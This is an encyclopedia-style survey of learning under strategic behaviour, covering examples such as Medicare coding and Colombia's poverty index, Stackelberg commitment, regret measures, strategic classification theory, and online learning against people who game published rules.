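# Learning in the Presence of Strategic Behaviour

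## The problem and the ideas it needs

Learning in the presence of strategic behaviour is a research area on the border of machine learning and economics. It studies learning algorithms whose data come from people, firms or other algorithms that have a stake in the result and adjust to it. Textbook methods assume that the data would look the same whatever the algorithm did with them. This assumption is harmless for predicting the weather but doubtful for predicting who will repay a loan, since applicants who know that a bank counts credit accounts can open a few more. The learner is the party or algorithm that fits a rule or a strategy to data. A respondent is a party that supplies data to the learner or is judged by the rule, and that acts to get a better result for itself. Podimata (2025) gives "strategic classification" and "performative prediction" as alternatives to the name for the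 field in her title, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*.

### Medicare's risk scores

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays private plans a fixed sum for each member who joins them. To avoid underpaying for the sick, it multiplies a base rate by a risk score, which predicts a person's spending from demographics and recorded diagnoses. The model behind the score is built from data on traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors for each service, so they have little incentive to record every diagnosis. Hammond, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The Medicare Advantage program*, told MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, that private plans have a financial reason to record more diagnoses and the staff and systems to do so. They estimated that members of private plans had risk scores about 8% higher than similar people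 in traditional Medicare in 2016, and about 17% higher in 2023. Diagnoses predicted spending less well in private plans, where recording them raised the payment, than in traditional Medicare, where it earned doctors little.

From 2024 to 2026, the government phased in a new version of the model, designed to reduce the differences in coding. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) puts the gap for 2026 at about 10%. A cut required by law removes most of that, and the remaining 4% or so costs $22 billion. Not all of it is gaming, which means changing the learner's inputs without changing the quality being predicted. Some plans submit fraudulent diagnoses, but plans also keep fuller records than doctors in traditional Medicare do, and MedPAC cannot separate the causes with the data it has. A larger sum, $57 billion, arises because people who cost less than their scores predict tend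 to choose private plans.

The insurers' side disputes the size of the coding gap, though neither side puts it at zero. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by the agency that runs Medicare which found a gap of only 1.5–2%. Hammond and colleagues point to outside studies with estimates between 8.4% for 2014 and 18.6% for 2021, all from before the new model.

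### Two classical assumptions

Learning theory has mostly relied on one of two accounts of where data come from. *Learning in the Presence of Strategic Behavior*, the description of a 2017 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, calls them "two extreme views".

In the milder setting, nature draws each example independently from one fixed but unknown distribution. An example pairs some features $x$ with an outcome $y$, and the learner looks for the rule $f$ with the smallest expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))]$, where $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. With enough examples, a sufficiently simple rule that does well on the sample will do about as well on new cases, but this depends on the new cases coming from the same distribution. In *Learning in the Presence of Strategic Behavior*, a talk given the same autumn, Chen (2017) objected that data scientists treat records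 as independent samples although potentially strategic people own or generate them.

The harsher model replaces nature with an adversary. The adversary may alter each input by any $\delta$ within a permitted range and picks the alteration that causes the greatest loss, so the learner minimises $\mathbb{E}[\max_\delta \ell(y, f(x+\delta))]$. In the sequential version, the adversary chooses each round's data after watching what the learner has done. A guarantee proved in this model holds against anyone with the same powers, including self-interested respondents, but it is weaker because it must cover the worst case.

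*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured how much accuracy an image classifier loses when it is trained against a worst-case adversary. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier trained in the ordinary way got 93.1% of untouched pictures right, while the same architecture trained against a worst-case adversary got 79.8%, a loss of 13.3 points. Under worst-case attack, the second classifier's accuracy fell to 45.5%. Self-interested opponents, who each wanted one particular wrong label for each class, did much less harm, and its accuracy against them averaged 69.9%.

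Colombia's poverty index shows how knowing people's incentives can help a learner predict where they will manipulate data. From 1994, municipal officials interviewed households and computed a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. In 1997 the government gave local officials the formula. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) found a sharp step at exactly 47 in the distribution of scores from 1998 onward. They also identified about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously alike, 97% of whom scored below the threshold, many between 35 and 47. Someone trying to wreck the index would also have pushed poor families above the threshold, but officials looking for votes had no reason to do so. A learner who knew what the officials wanted could therefore have guessed in advance where the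 scores would be distorted.

Ehrenberg and colleagues formalise this by giving the opponent a utility $u$ and letting it choose the alteration $\delta$ that maximises $u(y, f(x+\delta))$. The worst-case adversary is the special case of an opponent that gains from every error, and a learner that refuses to rule out any utility returns to worst-case training. Knowing something about $u$ lets the learner be more accurate, but if it is wrong about $u$, it is vulnerable to the opponent it actually faces.

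Respondents can also share an interest with the learner. An applicant who will repay a loan wants the bank to find that out. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer made this point in the abstract of a 2021 keynote published by NeurIPS: "This setting is not adversarial, but it is also not fully cooperative."

### The agenda, 2017 to 2021

The organisers of the 2017 workshop sorted the territory between the two pictures into four kinds of problem.

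The first item on their list is data from interested parties. One example is a survey about the quality of universities, filled in by academics whose own universities stand to gain or lose from the results. Another is a navigation app that can learn how slow an uncertain road is only by sending a driver down it, which no driver wants. The drivers in this case decline to produce the data rather than lie. *Spotlights* (Podimata, Zuo and colleagues, 2017) lists a short talk on "strategyproof" linear regression that also belongs under this heading, since it concerns fitting a line to data from people who might misreport.

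The organisers' next problem is to learn about the strategic behaviour itself. For example, an economist may want to infer what goods are worth to competing buyers from their bids, which depend on what each buyer expects the others to do. Another problem uses learning as a model of interaction, to study what a group of learning agents does together. An example in the workshop text is swarms of robots that must learn to act jointly, and NeurIPS's *Spotlights* include a method for collaborative games in which each player sees only part of the situation.

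The last heading covers several learners working on the same or related questions. Rival drug companies, for example, may be testing the same treatment. Each would rather keep its findings to itself, but society gains if they share, so someone has to design an incentive to share. The headings overlap, since competing learners also interact and generate each other's data. They are best read as a list of places where the classical assumptions fail, each for a different reason.

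In June 2019 the workshop moved to EC, the main conference on economics and computation, in Phoenix. Its organisers, Omer Ben-Porat, Nika Haghtalab, Yishay Mansour and Tim Roughgarden, repeated the four headings almost word for word in their call, *Learning in the Presence of Strategic Behavior (EC 2019 Workshop)* (2019). They also addressed the same four communities as in 2017 (machine learning, economics, theoretical computer science and social computing) and planned invited talks by experts from fields including operations research.

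In 2021 there were two workshops on the subject instead of one. NeurIPS (2021) announced them for consecutive days in December, with a shared call for papers and poster session, citing the growing popularity of such studies. Ben-Porat, Haghtalab, Annie Liang, Mansour and David Parkes ran the Monday workshop under the old name. Bechavod, Heidari, Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic ran *Learning and Decision-Making with Strategic Feedback* on the Tuesday.

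By the time of the joint call, four years later, work on data from interested parties had split into named specialities. These included strategic classification, in which people alter their features to pass a known test, and performative prediction, in which a model changes the data it will later be applied to. The call also listed fairness in lending and employment, the causal effects behind strategic interactions, field experiments with real users, and people who reason imperfectly. None of these topics appears in the 2017 text. The call also covered learning in competitive and cooperative groups of agents, and the accepted papers include one by Julian Stastny and colleagues on agents that fail to cooperate because their makers trained them to different standards of fairness. The call for a 2022 workshop on learning with strategic agents, circulated by Tran-Thanh (2022), listed coalitions,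 collective action and cooperation first.

### Best response, equilibrium and commitment

Work under all these headings uses a few ideas from game theory, and one small game from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) is enough to define them. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
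| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the row player picks Up, the column player's best response is Left, which gives 1 instead of 0, and if the row player picks Down, it is Right. The row player's best response is always Up, which gives 1 instead of 0 against Left and 3 instead of 2 against Right. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player is playing a best response to the rest. The only one in this game is Up and Left, where both players get 1.

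If the players chose Down and Right, the row player would get 2 and the column player 1, which is better for the row player than the equilibrium and no worse for the column player. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change can make one player better off without making another worse off, so Down and Right is Pareto-optimal and the equilibrium is not.

If the row player moves first and binds herself to a strategy, the game becomes a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and best-responds. If she commits to Down, the column player plays Right and she gets 2. Announcing Down without being bound to it would not work, because she would gain by switching back to Up once he had settled on Right, and he knows this.

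She can do better still by committing to a randomised strategy. If she plays Down with probability $p$, Right gives him a payoff of $p$ and Left gives him $1-p$, so he chooses Right whenever $p$ exceeds one half. Her own payoff against Right is $3(1-p) + 2p = 3 - p$, which grows as $p$ shrinks, so she wants the smallest $p$ at which he still chooses Right. At $p = 0.51$ her payoff is 2.49. At exactly one half he is indifferent, and the usual convention is to break the tie in the leader's favour, as *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (2019) states in its definitions. Her payoff is then 2.5, which is the Stackelberg value of the game, the most a leader can get by committing to one fixed, possibly randomised, strategy. His payoff falls to 0.5, half of what he got in equilibrium, so the leader's gain from commitment can come partly at the follower's expense.

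A bank that publishes its lending rule is the leader, and its applicants are the followers. The learner is not always the leader, though, because an opponent who can predict how a learning algorithm will react may take that role.

### Regret

To commit well, the row player has to know the table. A learner often starts without it and finds out what pays over many rounds. The standard yardstick for such a learner is external regret: how much better the best single action would have done against the same sequence of events. If the learner plays $a_t$ in round $t$, the other side plays $b_t$, and $u$ is the learner's payoff, then after $T$ rounds

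$$R(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, b_t) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t).$$

If the learner randomises, $R(T)$ is its total regret over $T$ rounds, averaged over its random choices. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret per round, $R(T)/T$, goes to zero as $T$ grows. Its total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than $T$. If total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, for example, it is on the order of 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

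The no-regret guarantee is strong in that it needs no fixed distribution, and some algorithms achieve it against any sequence the other side produces. When every player is a no-regret learner, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by switching permanently to one fixed action while the others carried on as before.

That last clause is also the promise's weakness. Suppose the row player in the table picks Up every round and the column player best-responds with Left. She earns 1 per round. Down would have earned 0 against Left, so her regret is zero. Now suppose she picks Down every round and he best-responds with Right. She earns 2 per round, but Up would have earned 3 against Right, so her regret grows by 1 every round. Always playing Up therefore gives her lower external regret than always playing Down, even though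 it earns her half as much, because the formula changes her actions but keeps his fixed.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, called the comparison behind external regret a "peculiar situation", because the opponent reacts to what the learner did while the learner somehow secretly plays something else. They proposed policy regret, which compares the learner's result with what a fixed action would have earned if the learner had played it from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Their proof uses an opponent who looks only at the learner's first move and, if it was the wrong one, inflicts the maximum loss in every later round. The learner's external regret in that game is zero. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can keep policy regret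 low by holding each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory and judging it by its average result, which then mostly reflects the opponent's reaction to it. Learning is slower this way. With finitely many actions, their bound on policy regret over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for external regret.

A self-interested opponent makes the problem easier, up to a point. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) first gives a case in which low external regret forces high policy regret and vice versa. It then shows that the conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that change course slowly, as the common ones do. However, the result counts only reactions to a window of recent moves shorter than about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, and a slow learner hardly changes in that time. A row player would have to keep playing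 Down for longer than that to teach such an opponent to answer with Right, so neither guarantee covers the extra payoff she could gain by commitment.

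## Gaming a published classifier

In the simplest case of strategic classification, the learner publishes its rule once and people respond once. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this case, and most work on the subject builds on that model.

The idea of a learner who commits first and expects a reaction is a little older. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models an email provider as the leader and the senders of email as the follower. The follower rewrites messages to get past the filter, with a penalty that grows as the new version moves further from the original. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old email and tested them on later messages from four collections. On three of the four, filters that anticipated a reaction did better than standard ones. The fourth covered only about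 three months, and most methods performed similarly on it, probably because the messages had had little time to change. The later messages were real, so the results reflect what spammers actually did, along with every other change in email over that time.

Brückner and Scheffer looked for the rule that does best on the training sample, while Hardt and colleagues wanted one that is provably close to the best for the whole population the sample was drawn from.

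### The model

Each person has features $x$, drawn from a distribution $D$, and a true label $h(x)$, which is $+1$ for the qualified and $-1$ for the unqualified. A cost function $c(x, y)$ gives the price of changing one's features from $x$ to $y$. The game has two moves:

1. The learner, who knows $c$ and has a sample of people with their true labels, publishes a rule $f$ that assigns $+1$ (accept) or $-1$ (reject) to every possible set of features.
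2. Each respondent, who knows $f$ and $c$, presents features $\Delta(x)$, which may be the true ones, and pays $c(x, \Delta(x))$.

The learner's payoff is its accuracy, and the respondents' payoff is the average result minus the average cost:

$$\text{learner: } \Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))], \qquad \text{respondents: } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))].$$

The true label in the first formula depends on the original $x$, so nobody becomes more qualified by changing their features. Every change in this model is therefore gaming.

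Acceptance is worth $+1$ and rejection $-1$, so a person who turns a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. Someone the rule already accepts has no reason to change their features. Someone it rejects looks for the lowest-cost features that it would accept and adopts them if they cost less than 2. If they cost more, changing would leave the person worse off than being rejected, so they keep their original features. At exactly 2 the person is indifferent, and Hardt and colleagues assume that they don't change. The number 2 only sets the scale for expressing costs relative to the value of acceptance.

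The running example in *Strategic Classification* is a school that has noticed that children from homes with many books do better. If the school uses the number of books to choose its pupils, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose that a child is qualified exactly when the home has more than 100 books, that each extra book costs 0.05, and that parents will spend less than 2 to get their child in. They will then add fewer than 40 books. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, every home with more than 60 books gets its child in. If it publishes 140 instead, a home with $b$ books has to buy $140 - b$ more. This costs $0.05(140 - b)$, which is below 2 exactly when $b$ is above 100, so the stricter cut-off accepts exactly the qualified children.

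The parents do less well. A family with 101 books buys 39 more for 1.95 and ends up with a payoff of $-0.95$, barely better than the $-1$ it would get if rejected. The burden on qualified people became a separate research topic.

### Separable costs

The book example is easy because the cost has a special form. Hardt and colleagues call a cost function separable if

$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\},$$

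where $c_1$ depends only on where a person starts and $c_2$ only on where he ends up. They also require that everyone has some option that costs nothing. With books, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 0.05 times the number of books. Another case is a linear cost, in which each feature has a price per unit and the total change in value is the cost, or zero if the total is negative.

When costs are separable, everyone who moves to gain acceptance chooses the accepted point with the lowest $c_2$. This is because a person starting from $x$ minimises $c_2(y) - c_1(x)$ over the accepted points $y$, and $c_1(x)$ does not depend on his choice. If that lowest value is $s$, the people who end up accepted are those with $c_1(x) > s - 2$. The learner could therefore replace any rule with "accept if $c_2(y) \geq s$" and accept the same people.

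This reduces the search over all possible rules to a search for one number. The algorithm computes one candidate threshold from each training example and adds the option of rejecting everyone. It then counts how many examples each candidate would get wrong after gaming and publishes the one with the fewest errors.

It also explains a result that Hardt and colleagues found surprising. Their algorithm is efficient and near-optimal even when $h$ belongs to a class of rules that no efficient algorithm can learn from ordinary data. The learner never has to work out $h$, because respondents would move across any finer distinctions it drew. However, "near-optimal" here means close to the best accuracy any rule can reach once people have responded, which may be low. Suppose children were qualified exactly when their home had an even number of books. Any parent could change whether the number was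 even by buying one book, and every threshold would be right about half the time. The algorithm would quickly find a rule with about 50% accuracy.

### Why general costs are hard

In cases between separable and arbitrary costs, respondents can alter their data in several ways and use the one with the lowest cost. If there are $k$ ways, each with a separable cost, the learner has to choose $k$ thresholds together, and the running time of Hardt and colleagues' algorithm grows exponentially with $k$. Any cost function on a finite population has this form if $k$ is large enough.

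For general costs, they proved that finding a near-optimal rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also efficiently solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a population. The puzzle has $m$ clauses, each listing three conditions such as "A is true" or "B is false", and the task is to choose one condition from every clause so that no two choices contradict each other.

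Every move in the population costs either 1.5 or 2.5, and respondents make only the moves that cost 1.5. Each pair of clauses has its own group of qualified people. The learner cannot accept them where they are, because an enormous unqualified group would move to the same place, so it can only accept a position nearby. Each such position stands for two compatible conditions, one from each clause, and accepting it also lets in two unqualified groups, one for each condition. The group sizes are chosen so that the qualified people let in outnumber the unqualified ones only if the learner lets in every qualified group while using the same $m$ conditions throughout, one per clause. The margin is so small that using even one more condition removes it. So the learner can do better than rejecting everyone exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

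This construction is impossible with separable costs, because all respondents then head for the same point, whereas here each group has its own set of points it can reach. The problem remains hard even when the learner knows everyone's true label, so the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of data. But the theorem concerns getting within a margin of the optimum that shrinks as the population grows. It does not rule out an efficient algorithm that always gets within a fixed margin, such as one percentage point.

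### The review-spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tried their algorithm on data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users post short reviews, or "tips", about places. The data set has 7,076 tips, half of them spam. They kept the 15 of its 60 features that best separate spam from other tips and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

The cost was meant to reflect the income that a spammer loses by changing a message. Removing a link or a phone number defeats the purpose of the spam, so lowering either count by one standard deviation cost 1. Gaining followers also cost 1 per standard deviation, while adding words or capital letters cost only 0.1. Hardt and colleagues called these values "rather arbitrary" and tested how much errors in them mattered. The simulated spammers responded to a true cost that combined the linear cost with a squared-distance term, while the algorithm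 received only a linear cost with random noise in its coefficients. The test also varied how much spammers would pay.

The strategic algorithm was more accurate than a linear support vector machine, a standard method that separates two classes with a straight boundary, even when there was only a little gaming and the algorithm assumed the wrong costs. A hybrid that treated the support vector machine's score as another feature that is costly to change did better still over a wide range of settings.

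Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, later reran the experiment and reported accuracy figures. A standard classifier got 81% of the tips right when nobody responded to it and about 54% when spammers did. Guessing would give 50%. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69% when the true cost was almost purely linear, but its accuracy fell quickly to 50% as the squared-distance part grew, so it is much less robust than the original paper suggests. Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method, which puts a smoothed version of the respondents' best response into the training objective, stayed at about 80% once the squared-distance part made up at least a fifth of the cost. Part of its advantage comes from training on the true cost, which the older algorithm cannot use because that cost is not separable.

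The squared-distance term was included because a linear cost adds up all the changes before cutting the total off at zero, so one change can offset another. A spammer could remove links at no cost by shedding followers at the same time. Unless the classifier's boundary lines up exactly with the cost, such moves can take any message across it. Real spammers don't have this option, and the example shows how much the tidy results depend on the form of the cost. Neither experiment involved actual spammers responding to the classifier. The figures measure how well each method performs against simulated opponents who know the rule and respond perfectly.

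### Curved boundaries

Most later work replaces separable costs, which *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2025) calls "somewhat restrictive", with the distance between the old and new features. With a straight boundary this changes little. Everyone who moves goes straight towards the boundary and starts within a fixed distance of it, their reach. Gaming shifts the boundary by that distance, so the learner can shift it back in advance, as the school did with its cut-off of 140. A straight line can still separate the qualified from the unqualified after gaming if one could before.

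*Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that curved boundaries are different. Everyone within reach of the published accepted region ends up accepted. If that region is a disc of radius $\rho$ and the reach is $r$, the effective region is a disc of radius $\rho + r$. The learner therefore cannot end up accepting a disc of radius below $r$, however small a disc it publishes. For the same reason, it cannot accept only a strip narrower than the reach, or a region with sharp outward corners. Small rejected pockets inside an accepted region disappear.

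Neural networks are useful partly because a large enough one can approximate almost any pattern. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld's main conclusion is that this no longer holds once people respond, because no published rule can produce the finer patterns. In their worst case, every qualified person on a line has unqualified neighbours just to the left and right. A flexible rule could classify everyone correctly if nobody moved. When people do move, any rule that admits a qualified person also admits at least one of the neighbours, so the learner does no better than by rejecting everybody. Gaming removes every distinction except a threshold under separable costs, but under distance costs it removes only those finer than people's reach. In their simulations, the best possible curved rule still beat the best straight one by a wide margin when the two classes were hard to tell apart.

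The best response to a neural network is also hard to compute. Nobody has a formula for it, and the usual method of following a slope fails because the decision jumps from reject to accept. An earlier workaround has respondents climb the network's underlying score instead, but this makes some of them move further than they need to, while others who could have been accepted do not move. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) returns to the definition of a best response and searches directly for the accepted point with the lowest cost, provided that cost is below 2.

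The new method found more successful gaming than the old one on eight of nine data sets, in tests on small neural networks trained in the ordinary way. It found that 12.8% of bank customers in one data set could change their result, while the old method found 0.4%. For borrowers in another, the figures were 20.9% and 5.0%. Both methods discard any move that fails or costs too much, so even the higher figures are lower bounds. Tests that relied on the old method will have made classifiers look safer than they were.

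Defending the networks proved harder than attacking them. The best-performing training method in the 2026 paper accounts for how the responses shift as the network changes. It had the highest accuracy on six of the nine data sets and tied for first on another, but was usually only one to five percentage points better than ordinary training. In an earlier workshop paper, *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025), an ordinary network for credit data was right 73.6% of the time on untouched data and 50.0% after applicants responded. Training against the new responses raised accuracy after applicants responded to only 54.3% and lowered accuracy on untouched data to 62.5%.

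### More than one test

In Hardt and colleagues' model, a person faces one rule once, but job applicants and students usually face several in a row. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) points out that someone who has passed one stage can forget about it and adapt to the next. If an employer applied two tests at once, an applicant would need a single set of features that passes both. If the tests come one after the other, the applicant can lengthen a CV for a filter that rewards detail and then shorten it for a recruiter who likes brevity, even if no single CV would pass both. Splitting a demanding test into stages can therefore make it easier to game.

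A sequence of tests can also help the learner if people return to it repeatedly. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), a person moves up and down through levels with rising rewards. At each level a test promotes him, demotes him or, if the evidence is unclear, leaves him where he is. Unlike in the original model, he can raise his score either by gaming or by real improvement. Gaming takes less effort per point, so a person who looks only one step ahead will always game.

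Improvement lasts, though, while people have to game the test again every round. Suppose that gaining a point of real skill takes 1 unit of effort, faking a point takes 0.6, and people keep 90% of their skill from one round to the next. Once someone has built up the skill, maintaining each point takes 0.1 units per round, compared with 0.6 for faking it. Huang and colleagues show that if the tests get harder in small enough steps, a person who never games can do better in the long run than one who never improves. With other sequences of tests, gaming works better, and completely unqualified people can reach very high levels.

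### Respondents who affect one another

In the original model, one parent's purchases don't affect another's. Hossain and colleagues observe that if all parents bought books, books would stop being cheap. Suppose the price rises from 0.05 to 0.08. Parents will then add fewer than 25 books, and the cut-off of 140 will admit only children whose homes started with more than 115. The school turns away qualified children because it based the cut-off on the old price, and the cut-off then led parents to buy books, which raised the price.

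Economists call such side effects externalities, and they need not work through prices. If a few applicants falsely claim to be top of their class, a university may not notice, but if dozens do, it will start checking. Each applicant's best response then depends on what the others do as well as on the rule, so the learner has to predict a Nash equilibrium among the applicants and choose the rule that performs best at that equilibrium.

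The learner can prepare for the equilibrium only if it is unique, since otherwise there would be no way to tell which one will arise. Hossain and colleagues prove uniqueness under three conditions: each person's cost is the squared distance moved, any two people do each other equal harm, and the total harm to each person is a smooth, convex function of everyone's moves. The second condition lets them define a potential, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a person's payoff when only that person changes their move. At an equilibrium, no one can raise the potential alone. The other two conditions give the potential only one peak, which standard methods find quickly.

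The proof also covers some kinds of harm that break the third condition, such as an audit risk that grows with both people's exaggerations, if the harm is weak enough relative to people's own costs. In tests on synthetic data, a classifier trained as if nobody would respond to it did poorly in nearly every setting. It did less badly when costs and externalities were high, because people then stayed closer to the truth. Hossain and colleagues assume that the learner knows how the respondents affect each other, which most schools or banks don't know.

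### Costs that the learner gets wrong

Even without externalities, the learner needs to know what respondents pay. Podimata says that work in the field generally assumes this knowledge, with only a couple of exceptions. If books cost 0.04 rather than 0.05, parents will buy up to 49 of them, and the cut-off of 140 will admit every child whose home started with more than 90. This error is minor if few homes started with between 91 and 100 books, but ruinous if most unqualified children come from such homes.

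In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, even a small error in the estimated cost can reduce accuracy to a trivial level in the worst case. They were thinking particularly of public policy, where a government may have only one chance to set a rule. They propose listing the plausible costs and choosing the rule with the best worst-case result across the list.

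Levanon and Rosenfeld had tried the same idea on a small synthetic problem, in which the learner overestimated the cost of changing features by a factor of four. A learner who trusted the estimate got 74% accuracy, one who prepared for a wide range of costs around it got 91%, and one who knew the true cost got almost everything right. The range happened to include the true cost, but a learner who has never seen anyone respond cannot check this.

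## Learning when the responses are hidden or unknown

A school that publishes a new cut-off every year sees how people respond, unlike a learner with only one chance, but it sees only what they report. If the cut-off is 140 books, many families will report exactly 140, and the school cannot tell which of them started with 139 and which with 101. The applications also depend on the cut-off, so last year's do not directly show what families would have reported if it had been 120.

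### What people can change

Researchers often describe people's options with a manipulation graph, which Hanrui Zhang and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2021. Each point of the graph is a possible set of features, and an arrow runs from $x$ to $x'$ if someone whose true features are $x$ can present $x'$ instead. Hardt and colleagues' model would have an arrow wherever a change costs less than 2. If the rule rejects someone at $x$, they follow an arrow to a point that it accepts, or stay at $x$ if there is no such point. The maximum degree, $k$, is the largest number of arrows leaving any point, and so the most alternatives a person can have.

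People's options affect how much data the learner needs. The VC dimension of a class of rules measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of people whom the rules can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible combination. Straight lines in a plane can sort three people in every combination but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. The higher the dimension, the more examples the learner needs before good results on a sample carry over to new cases.

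Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, defined a strategic version. They replace each rule $f$ by its effective rule, $f'(x) = f(\Delta_f(x))$, which gives the result for someone with true features $x$ after that person has responded to $f$. The strategic VC dimension is the ordinary VC dimension of the effective rules. If it equals $D$, a learner with unaltered training data needs on the order of

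$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left[D \log\frac{D}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

examples to get within $\epsilon$ of the best rule in the class with probability at least $1-\delta$.

With separable costs, the dimension is at most 2 however flexible the class is, because people's responses leave only the simplest distinctions. This holds even if some people would rather be rejected, like the low-paid workers without sick leave who did not want a COVID test early in the pandemic. For straight-line rules on $d$ features, if a given change costs everyone the same, the dimension is at most $d+1$, as it is without gaming. If costs vary from person to person, the dimension is infinite even with two features, so no amount of data guarantees a good rule. This is because each person's reachable region can have its own shape, and straight lines can cut into any combination of these regions.

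### Stackelberg regret

When people arrive one at a time, the learner publishes a rule $f_t$ in each round, sees what the person presents and then learns the true label $y_t$. Let $r_t(f)$ be what the person in round $t$ would present in response to $f$. The learner's external regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f_t, r_t(f_t), y_t) \;-\; \min_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f, r_t(f_t), y_t),$$

and its Stackelberg regret is

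$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f_t, r_t(f_t), y_t) \;-\; \min_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f, r_t(f), y_t).$$

The formulas differ only in the last term. External regret evaluates each alternative rule on what people presented in response to the rules actually used, while Stackelberg regret evaluates it on what they would have presented in response to the alternative. Stackelberg regret resembles policy regret in repeated games, but is simpler because each person reacts only to the current rule.

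*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) showed that a learner sometimes cannot keep both low. In its example, people have two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and can move a distance of up to 0.1. The learner can use rule A, which accepts people if $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 1, or rule B, which accepts them if $x_2$ is at most $0.5x_1 + 0.25$. Three quarters of the people are qualified and start at $(0.65, 0.3)$, just short of A's line. The rest form three small groups elsewhere. The table shows how often each rule misclassifies people based on the features they present.

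| | People responding to A | People responding to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged by A** | 20% | 90% |
| **Judged by B** | 5% | 25% |

When A is the rule, the large group moves across the line and A accepts them. When B is the rule, they already qualify under B and stay where they are, so A would reject them all.

When the learner uses A, it is wrong 20% of the time, and when it uses B, 25%, so A is the better rule. But B would have been wrong only 5% of the time on the data that people presented to A, so the external regret of using A grows by 0.15 per round. Using B every round brings no external regret, because A would have done far worse on the same data, but Stackelberg regret grows by 0.05 per round. No mix of the rules brings both regrets to zero, because a learner that uses A in a share $p$ of rounds has external regret of at least $0.15p$ per round and Stackelberg regret of $0.05(1-p)$.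 An algorithm that drives per-round external regret to zero will therefore settle on B, the worse rule.

### Learning from one person at a time

According to Podimata, Jinshuo Dong and colleagues were the first to study the online problem, in 2018. They assumed that people want to get as far past the boundary as they can, and found conditions on costs under which the learner's loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of its rule. The learner can then use standard methods, trying a rule, observing the loss and gradually adjusting the rule to reduce it. With these methods, its Stackelberg regret per round goes to zero.

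If people care only about getting across the boundary, the loss jumps as the rule changes, so the learner has no gradient to follow. Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case called Grinder, which must be given $\delta$, the furthest that people can move. Someone who presents $r$ must have started within $\delta$ of it, and would have ended up within $2\delta$ of it under any other rule. The learner therefore knows how any rule with a boundary more than $2\delta$ from $r$ would have classified that person. Each round gives the learner information about many rules, and Grinder's Stackelberg regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the data.

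The strategic perceptron, which Saba Ahmadi and others introduced in 2021, is faster but needs a clear gap between the qualified and the unqualified. It adapts the perceptron, a classic algorithm that shifts its boundary after each mistake. The total number of mistakes has a limit that depends on the width of the gap and how far people can move. Podimata notes that this guarantee holds even if the learner does not know how hard it is for people to move.

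The textbook method for rules of any shape is the halving algorithm, which assumes that one rule in a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ is perfect. It decides each case by a majority vote of the rules that have not yet made a mistake, then discards those that were wrong. Each mistake the algorithm makes removes at least half of the remaining rules, so with 1,000 rules it makes at most nine mistakes.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) showed that the halving algorithm can keep making mistakes forever once people respond. Its example is a star graph, in which people can move between a central point and any of, say, ten outer points. Each of ten rules accepts a different outer point and nothing else. A qualified person at the centre can reach every outer point, so any of the rules on its own would accept her. But only one rule in ten accepts each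 outer point, so the majority vote accepts nothing and rejects her. Since none of the rules made this mistake, the algorithm discards none of them and will repeat the mistake each time someone like her arrives.

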